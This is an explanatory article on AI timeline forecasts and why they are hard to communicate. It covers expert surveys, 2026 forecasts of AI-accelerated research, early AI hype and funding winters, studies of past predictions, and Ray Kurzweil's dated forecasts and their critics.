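# Public communication of AI timelines and the difficulty of conveying urgency

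## What an AI timeline claims, and what it takes for one to feel urgent

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of capability. People who build or study AI have made such forecasts publicly since the 1950s, at first mostly as promises and in recent years more often as warnings. The forecasts bear on decisions with long lead times, such as which trade a student learns or when a legislature starts work on a law that will take years to pass. Whether people act on a forecast is separate from whether it is good, and depends a good deal on what they think it claims.

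Forecasters attach dates to several levels of capability. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, so a highly capable system that nobody uses would not count. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though definitions differ. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), a term used mostly in surveys, means machines that outperform people at nearly all tasks, though the wording varies. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best human minds in nearly every field. Some specialists think the term "AGI" is no longer very useful. Henry Papadatos, who directs the French non-profit SaferAI, told The Guardian, as reported in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, that the term made sense when AI systems played chess and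 Go but means less now that they are already fairly general.

Even careful people misunderstand each other about AI timelines, because a "timeline" might count down to any of several events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists half a dozen, including the arrival of a system with some particular ability, the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. Two people who both say "2027" can therefore be predicting very different things.

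### A spread of probabilities

A competent forecaster gives a probability for each of many years. The single date in the newspaper is usually the *median*, the year by which she thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI in question will have arrived.

The best-known figures of this kind come from the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The group defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Assuming science continues without major disruption, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

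An editor could report that forecast as "AI researchers see one chance in ten that machines will beat us at everything by 2027" or as "Even odds that human-level AI will still not exist in 2047". Both headlines are accurate, but the first draws on the early tail of the distribution and the second on its middle, so either one alone will probably mislead readers. Those who see only the first may think that experts expect such machines by 2027, though the experts see a 90% chance that they won't exist by then. Those who see only the second may think that nothing will happen before the late 2040s, though the experts see a 40% chance that such machines will arrive between 2027 and 2047.

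Real headlines have been cruder. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reduced the survey to its median and left out the 10%. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* used the same median, also without the 10%, and the rest of its headline promised the year in which AI "will take control". The article itself acknowledged that the researchers had not predicted this.

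AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* sensibly recommends giving two points on the curve, never the median alone. Its suggested wording, which pools answers about tasks with answers about occupations, is that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. This wording is honest, but few people would repeat it in conversation.

The survey team fitted a smooth curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent supplied, then averaged those curves to get the combined one. An average of 10% by 2027 could therefore mean that every respondent put the odds at one in ten, or that one in ten felt certain and the rest saw no chance. The individual answers ranged widely, so "researchers think" describes an average rather than a shared opinion.

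Small probabilities of early arrival are also hard to score afterwards. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median expert estimate gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the median answer in the same survey for a 10% chance was 2022. That year passed without high-level machine intelligence, as should happen nine times in ten if the forecast was sound, but it is still easy to remember the forecast as a false alarm.

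### How the definition moves the date

Grace and colleagues also asked a different random subset of their respondents when *all occupations* would become fully automatable, meaning that for any occupation one could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2116, about seventy years later than for HLMI, even though the two events seem nearly the same, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

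The gap has appeared in every edition of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) covers the first, from 2016, in which researchers gave even odds of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation of labour within 122. The newest edition came out in September 2026 and uses answers AI Impacts collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its main results as 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations.

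| Answers collected | Respondents | Even odds, every task (HLMI) | Even odds, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 (first published as 2059) | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Nobody knows what causes the gap, but Grace and colleagues suggest several possibilities. Respondents may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks, or they may predict when AI will be adopted rather than when it will be feasible, despite the instructions. The occupations question also came after a warm-up in which respondents estimated dates for automating the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may lead people to give later dates.

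The form of the question matters too. Respondents who were asked for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. The phrasing alone doubled the estimate, which suggests that many researchers have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked.

The direction of these forecasts therefore deserves more trust than the specific dates. Between 2022 and 2024 the HLMI date moved 18 years closer, and under either phrasing the 2023 answers were earlier than the previous year's combined figure. But forecasts don't always move earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which a small panel's HLMI date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant.

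Survey forecasts also depend on who answers. Of the 170 people in Müller and Bostrom's sample, 72 had attended a conference on AGI, and *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that the AGI groups gave the shortest timelines. The 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey may lean toward longer ones. About one in ten of the invited researchers replied, and Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks the sample under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues the team used to find researchers.

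### Where forecasts stood in autumn 2026

The longest timelines among the prominent forecasts came from a standing panel of AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers answers from April and May 2026, counts a commercial system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

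Readers can easily miss the "if". Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because medians taken across people do not multiply exactly. The question also concerns what a majority of panellists will agree on, rather than the event itself. A forum post, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, criticised an earlier question of this type, and the institute reworded its report so that readers would no longer mistake guesses about fellow panellists for plain probabilities.

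The panel may have underestimated how fast AI will progress. It also forecast AI's *time horizon*, the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For 80% success on software tasks, the median expert expected the best system to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organisation METR added a system from the AI company Anthropic that reached 3.1 hours. One benchmark cannot settle a forecast for 2050, but this system was already close to the year-end forecast with more than seven months left.

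Company leaders speak of much nearer dates. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might completely fail to meet this internal goal. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Neither statement is a forecast like those in surveys, and both companies gain when people believe the technology is close.

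That makes outside evidence valuable, and METR published some on 5 November. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the central finding that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Whether the acceleration compounds is the point in dispute. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, observed that if it does, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

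Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. Eli Lifland's median had been about 2030. The group also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65%. That milestone is close to the expert panel's AGI, for which the panel's figures imply a chance of about 20% by 2039. Mowshowitz thinks the revisions are in the right direction, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

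Working researchers' estimates span the whole range. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 researchers that the outlet Cybernews conducted in October 2026. About 22% said that AGI already exists and another 24% expected it within two years, yet 52% thought that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small, but it shows how widely people in one field can disagree when they answer the same question with the same definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a careers non-profit's review of forecasts from five kinds of experts, concludes that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts is especially reliable.

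### From hearing a forecast to acting on it

Before acting on a forecast, someone who does not work in AI has to understand it, believe it, feel that it concerns her, rank it above her other worries, and see something she could do. If 70% of the people who reached each step got past it, about 17% would get past all five. The 70% is illustrative, and people do not take the steps in strict order, but a message can lose most of its audience even if no single step stops most people.

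Even people who explain AI for a living can find claims about its pace hard to grasp. Luisa Rodriguez, presenting METR's findings in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, said she struggled to grasp "twice as fast". She translated it into a story about Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which in late 2023 could not look at a photo and two years later could work alone for more than 30 hours. METR claims that the next step of that size took one year. The story is much easier to grasp than a ratio, but the impression it gives depends heavily on the examples chosen. Vague wording can also confuse readers. When Lifland wrote that humanity might "no longer be in control" within 3 to 12 months, an OpenAI employee complained that some people use such phrases for extinction and others for something much milder.

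Timelines are hard to believe partly because outsiders can check very little. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgement. Listeners may also suspect the speaker's motives. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that dramatic scenarios amount to marketing for companies that need to raise enormous sums.

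People may understand and believe a forecast and still not connect it with their own lives. "Every task, better and more cheaply" doesn't mention any particular job, and a median date in the 2040s is after many people will have retired. Naming particular jobs might help, but if the warm-up explanation for the late occupation dates is right, it may also make the predicted change seem further off.

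Three things that people often confuse become distinct in the later steps. *Concern* is the worry a person reports when asked about an issue. *Salience* is how high they rank the issue against others, especially when nobody has prompted them. *Urgency* is the judgement that something must be done now because waiting will do more harm. A September 2026 poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) measured concern. A respondent can sincerely tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity, name housing prices as the country's biggest problem, and see no contradiction.

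The urgency of an AI timeline depends on how the forecast date compares with the time needed to prepare, so even a near date does not establish urgency by itself. The expert panel gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If a treaty with working inspections takes thirteen years to negotiate and staff, a government that starts in 2026 has about a 20% chance of finishing too late, and each year of delay raises that chance. If the treaty takes only three years, the government can reasonably wait and learn more. Forecasters who publish a year without the lead time leave out half of what their audience needs to judge urgency.

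For a timeline to feel urgent, people also need something they can do about it. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which is a task for perhaps a few hundred people. Mowshowitz's advice is more useful to an ordinary reader. He recommends having a plan that works whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027, though he leaves readers to work out the plan themselves.

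A person who stops at any of these points may not be making a mistake. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Eleven months later, the group had moved its dates most of the way back. Forecasters should revise their dates when they get new evidence, such as METR's report. But someone who rearranged her career after the first date and relaxed after the second would now be rearranging it again, and a neighbour who ignored all three could reasonably say she had avoided that disruption. Whether the neighbour was wise depends on what she would have needed to do in advance and how long it would have taken.

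## Early promises of thinking machines, 1957 to 1993

People who ignore AI timelines often do so because researchers have promised thinking machines since the 1950s, and for decades none arrived. Muehlhauser (2016), then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down many of these promises in the original texts. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers commonly exaggerate some of its best-known examples.

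### What the public heard

In the summer of 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort simple patterns. Rosenblatt (1958) told readers of his laboratory's magazine that they were "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* describes the perceptron as a room-sized grid of 400 light sensors. The New York Times ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself" on 13 July. According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, Rosenblatt also claimed that it would be possible to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line. The claim included no date, but newspaper readers could easily have assumed this would happen soon.

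Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics valued. He and his colleague Allen Newell turned the talk into a paper the next year. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. Simon also said that machines would handle the whole range of human problems "in a visible future", which is too vague to score. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) lists this kind of imprecision first among the reasons old long-range forecasts teach us so little.

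Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser found it in a text from 1960, so its deadline was 1980. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as rough manual work and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI. This doubt seems only partly justified, because under comparative advantage people can keep a job even when a machine would do it better. Simon's economic point is therefore consistent with his technical claim, which was badly wrong. The context does show that he was telling managers to expect human work to shift rather than end.

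Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is about thirty years, that forecast failed in the late 1990s. In 1961 he had been more careful, saying only that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his lifetime, which ended in 2016.

The most extreme quotation may be invented. In a November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a mobile robot built in California, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser was still hoping to find in 2016. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, said that many of Darrach's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also misspelled the robot's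 name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled thinking that AI could take anywhere from four to four hundred years, though the earliest record of him saying so is from 1981. The quotation doesn't belong on a list of failed forecasts, but Life's readers had no reason to doubt it.

The optimists were also not typical of their field. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered a survey about when computers would reach adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The last group was right, since computers had not reached that level by 2022. Some well-placed outsiders were unconvinced too. In 1961, when Minsky and John McCarthy made the optimistic case to John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, he asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

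### Funding collapses and lost credibility

The first major consequence of unmet promises came in 1966, when an advisory committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one. The US government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical review of AI for the British government, which relied on his review when it ended support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI funding at around the same time. Historians often call this period the first "AI winter".

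Missed promises were only part of the cause of the cuts to AI funding. Congress had told DARPA to favour military missions over basic research, which would have hurt AI whatever anyone had promised. Nils Nilsson, a historian of the field, even describes the decade from 1975 as "boomtimes", because the prospect of useful applications kept overall funding up.

Rosenblatt's approach suffered most. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple perceptrons could not do, and funding for research on neural networks, the family of systems that includes perceptrons, almost disappeared. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that the proofs alone did not settle the matter. In his account, the view that neural networks had to be abandoned won out because rival researchers, who programmed computers to manipulate symbols, had gained control of the field's resources and authority. Neural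 networks revived in the late 1980s, and today's language models are neural networks, so Rosenblatt had picked the right technology even though it took far longer than he predicted.

Researchers responded to the failures by making fewer public forecasts. In a collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, only three forecasts of human-level AI were made between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolate from computing power. The boom of the 1980s was mostly in "expert systems", programs that captured a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. One configured computer orders and saved its owner an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

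Older researchers had seen exaggerated promises before. Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune in 1982 that when funding was scarce the field had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". At a 1984 panel, senior researchers coined the phrase "AI winter" for the disaster they feared, and the moderator, Drew McDermott, urged colleagues to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". The market for expert systems collapsed a few years later anyway. The companies in that market had sold narrow tools, so this second winter is poor evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, though people often use it that way.

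### Good, Vinge and the first warnings

Most of these forecasts were promises, but the British mathematician I. J. Good was among the first to include a warning. In a 1965 article he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

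Good's warning takes up half a sentence and is easy to miss, but it gives a reason for urgency that the early promises lacked. If Good was right, people must work out how to control an ultraintelligent machine before the first one exists, because they may not get another chance afterwards.

His argument is weakest at the step from "better" to "explosion". For an explosion, each improvement has to make at least one more possible. If design problems get harder faster than the designers get smarter, progress slows. The 2026 debate over whether AI-driven acceleration compounds is about the same step.

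Good's predicted dates were poor, but his reasoning doesn't depend on them. In 1962 he guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that one would be built within the twentieth century. By 1970 his estimate was about 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 guess.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, reached a wider audience with his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which spread online. He argued that creating greater-than-human intelligence would end the human era, because the new minds would keep improving themselves faster than people could follow. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This is a better forecast than "within a generation" because events could prove either date wrong. Vinge was right about 2005,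 and as of autumn 2026 it is too early to judge the 2030 date.

### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to study such forecasts as a group. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median estimate if a source pooled several experts, and he made judgement calls on phrases such as "within thirty years". AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that this method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably mean much the same.

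Experts' predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) they attributed to non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. A popular explanation is that a date about twenty years off is near enough to make forecasters' work seem important and far enough away that nobody can prove them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

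Their comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, repeated it before anyone noticed. Then Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for expertise. The pair had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than on, say, a model or an argument. Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil therefore appeared in both groups, and Darrach, the Life journalist, counted as an expert. Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the kind of person who made them:

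| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data are very sparse, but the groups do look different. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction but argued that the broader conclusion still holds, because experts contradict each other, many of their predictions have failed, and psychologists would not expect forecasters to be very good at a task that gives them almost no feedback.

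AI Impacts' cleaned dataset cannot show that people have always predicted AI to be twenty years away, because it contains only 65 predictions, most of them made within twenty years of one another. Only six dated from before 1980, and all six gave unusually early dates. The sample also draws heavily on a few groups. Muehlhauser traced about 70% of it to the earliest AI scientists, a close group of 1990s futurists, and a single series of interviews. The AI timelines reported in the news come mostly from people who volunteer a date in public, and they tend to give dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answer surveys.

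The same data can be used to test a less flattering theory, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) proposed this as a "law", based on an observation by Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, and a similar one by the journalist Joel Garreau. In 1993 Maes gave a talk about people who had predicted that humans would one day upload their minds to computers. She plotted their predicted dates against the years in which they would turn seventy, and the two matched, but she did not keep the data. Kelly's own evidence was weak, since only about half of the forecasts he collected fell within the predictor's lifetime, even assuming everyone lived to be 100.

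Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version of the Maes-Garreau law, in which forecasters expect AI right at the end of their lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The looser version, in which forecasters expect AI within their lifetimes, did no better, since only 31 of 65 predicted dates fell within an 80-year lifespan. If hope of being saved from death influenced the predictions, older people should expect AI sooner, but the correlation between age and predicted waiting time is almost zero (−0.017). The data don't seem to support the law for human-level AI, though AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that it may still hold for uploading, which would save the forecaster from death directly.

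### What past failure proves

Until human-level AI exists, every forecast of its arrival that comes due will fail, however good the forecasters are. Part of the record of failure is therefore guaranteed, which weakens the sceptical inference that forecasters are wrong now because they have always been wrong. By 1900, every forecast of powered aeroplanes that had come due had failed too.

The record counts against the forecasters' judgement. Simon and Minsky were confident about something they had no way to practise predicting. Armstrong and Sotala sensibly conclude that everyone should be much less certain about any AI date, but greater uncertainty makes early dates more plausible as well as late ones.

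Someone who ignored every expert forecast and knew only that seventy years of research, from 1956 to 2026, had not produced human-level AI could still estimate when it might arrive. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, gives a 22% chance (20/91) that it arrives in the next twenty years. This estimate is generous because the rule assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year. Starting from a 1% chance for that year lowers the estimate to about 11% (20/189). Neither number is a serious forecast, since both ignore the technology, but distrust of forecasters alone cannot justify confidence that human-level AI is far away.

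Sceptics in the 1960s had a good technical argument. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. Computers also had very little processing power. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though doubtful, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine. Neither objection applies to neural networks running on modern hardware, so a sceptic in 2026 needs new arguments.

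Fortune's 1982 article warned of the "first-step fallacy", in which researchers get a simple program to work and conclude that they are already on the way to an intelligent one. The early programs worked on carefully simplified problems and failed on larger ones. Unlike them, today's systems do paid work on problems that nobody simplified for them, but the warning still applies because this doesn't show that the remaining steps are short.

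Recent forecasters have sometimes underestimated progress. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored forecasts that AI researchers made in 2016. The researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs by 2026, and it did so by 2021. They expected it to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but it still could not when the article appeared. *2025 in AI predictions* found that more recent predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated progress, though people who publish bold near-term predictions are more likely to expect a lot from AI.

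A person can also be right about AI without getting a date right. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls several people who staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important, including Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Matthews thought at the time that this was a bad bet, and he now thinks he was wrong.

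## Ray Kurzweil's dated forecasts and how they have scored

Few people have published as many dated forecasts about technology as Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built a machine in the 1970s that read printed text aloud to blind people and who joined Google in 2012. In 1999 he predicted human-level AI by 2029, and he has kept to that year since. He puts his success rate at 86%, while independent volunteers put it at less than half, even though dated forecasts should be easy to check.

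### Four books

In *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. In a review of his own record, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he also credits the book with predicting a worldwide communications network in the 1990s and the fall of the Soviet Union, which he expected decentralised communication to cause.

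*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contained hundreds of forecasts, grouped under the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would mostly use portable computers and speech-translating telephones would be common. By 2019, he expected a $1,000 computer to match the raw processing power of a human brain, displays in glasses and contact lenses to be the main way of communicating, and some people to be starting relationships with automated companions. He predicted human-level AI by 2029.

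In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would arrive in 2045. Vinge had used the word for the end of the human era, but Kurzweil uses it for a period of extremely fast change in which people merge with machines and become far more intelligent. *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes Vinge as deeply ambivalent about this future and Kurzweil as "only excited".

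*The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, Kurzweil expects tiny robots to enter the brain through its capillaries, and he told The Guardian that people will have expanded their intelligence a million-fold by 2045. The sixteen years between his two dates make his timetable much more gradual than the intelligence explosion I. J. Good described.

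### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil derives his dates from what he calls the law of accelerating returns (Kurzweil, 2001). Engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, so progress speeds up. Better computers, for example, help people design better computers. Success also attracts money, which speeds up progress further. Each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all as it reaches its limits. Vacuum tubes reached theirs in the 1950s, when engineers could no longer make them smaller and cheaper. These limits give researchers a strong reason to find a replacement, and Kurzweil expects new technologies to take over in time for the S-curves to join up into one continuing exponential.

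He also gives a simple mathematical version. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. V then grows exponentially, doubling at a fixed interval. He next adds total spending on computing, N, which also grows exponentially, and assumes that W grows at a rate proportional to N times V. With this change, each doubling of V takes less time than the one before.

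Kurzweil's evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, beginning with the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. For each one he worked out how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. The curve he fitted to these points starts in 1900 at roughly one calculation a day and reaches about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, covers only the last part of the chart. Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

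To turn the curve into a date for AI, Kurzweil estimated the brain's processing power. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 20 million billion calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023, a few years later than his 1999 book had said. He argues that even a large error in the brain estimate would hardly matter. By his formula, if matching the brain takes a thousand times more computing than he estimated, the date moves back by only about eight and a half years.

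Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is much harder to test when he applies it to progress in general. He recalls a Nobel laureate on a panel who said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they were a century away at the current rate of progress, but said the rate was doubling every decade, so that century's worth of progress would take only 25 years. A fixed ten-year doubling would give thirty years, and he gets 25 by assuming that the doublings also speed up. Nobody has a unit for "a year of progress", so neither he nor the laureate could have shown the other to be wrong.

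### From cheap computing to a mind

Kurzweil calls cheap hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence. The machine also needs the right software, and his favourite way to get it is to copy the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he argues in the 2005 book that the resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data they produce double every year, and that the ability to model the brain follows closely behind. He concludes that by the end of the 2020s computers should pass the Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from a person.

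The weakest step in Kurzweil's argument is the claim that understanding of the brain keeps pace with scanning. A very detailed scan can show which neurons connect to which, but someone still has to work out what the connections compute. He has no data points for this claim, whereas the computing chart has 49.

Developers built the AI systems of 2026 by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text, not by scanning brains. Kurzweil had suggested a similar approach in his 2001 essay, which proposed training large neural networks to understand language and then having computers read all of the world's literature. But he thought copying the brain was the more compelling route. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, he will have been right about the date and the importance of cheap computing, but mostly wrong about how people would use that computing.

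### The objections

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticised the software step of Kurzweil's argument in MIT Technology Review in 2011. They argued that the deeper scientists go into a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need for each further advance, an effect they called the "complexity brake". They also noted that Kurzweil's law is only an observed regularity and could stop holding.

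Kurzweil's equations assume that computing power grows in proportion to knowledge. If it grew only with the square root of knowledge, engineers would need four times the knowledge to get twice the power. With constant spending, computing power would then rise linearly instead of exponentially. Exponentially growing budgets would make it exponential again, but only for as long as the budgets kept growing that way. Kurzweil considers his assumption conservative because separate inventions multiply each other's effects. That is true of some inventions, but it doesn't show that the next one will be as easy to find as the last.

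Kurzweil replied to Allen in the same magazine that the brain is simpler than it looks. The genome, once compressed, holds only about 50 million bytes, and the brain's design has to fit into part of that, so its structures must repeat a great deal. This limits the length of the design's description, but a short description can still be very hard to understand. AI developers largely avoided the problem by building capable systems without understanding the brain, and they don't fully understand those systems either. The complexity brake may well slow neuroscience, but it is a weaker argument against AI than it seemed in 2011.

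Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose data Kurzweil had used in one of his charts, objected to the curve fitting. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006) he argued that what looks like exponential growth in nature is usually the early part of an S-curve. The two are nearly impossible to tell apart at first. When an exponential has reached a tenth of the S-curve's ceiling, the S-curve is only about 9% below it, a difference too small to see on a chart that spans fourteen powers of ten.

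Kurzweil accepts that every particular technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one has taken over at least four times in the history of computing, and that the physical limits of computation are too far away to matter this century. Those transitions are decent evidence that another will happen, but much weaker evidence that it will happen on schedule, as a forecast for a particular year requires.

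A third complaint is that the singularity is a substitute religion for nonbelievers. The journalist John Horgan made this case in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, and the science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod had already popularised the joke that it was "the rapture for nerds". Kurzweil has sometimes made the comparison easier. He answered "Not yet" when asked whether God exists, and he has arranged for a company to freeze his body if he dies.

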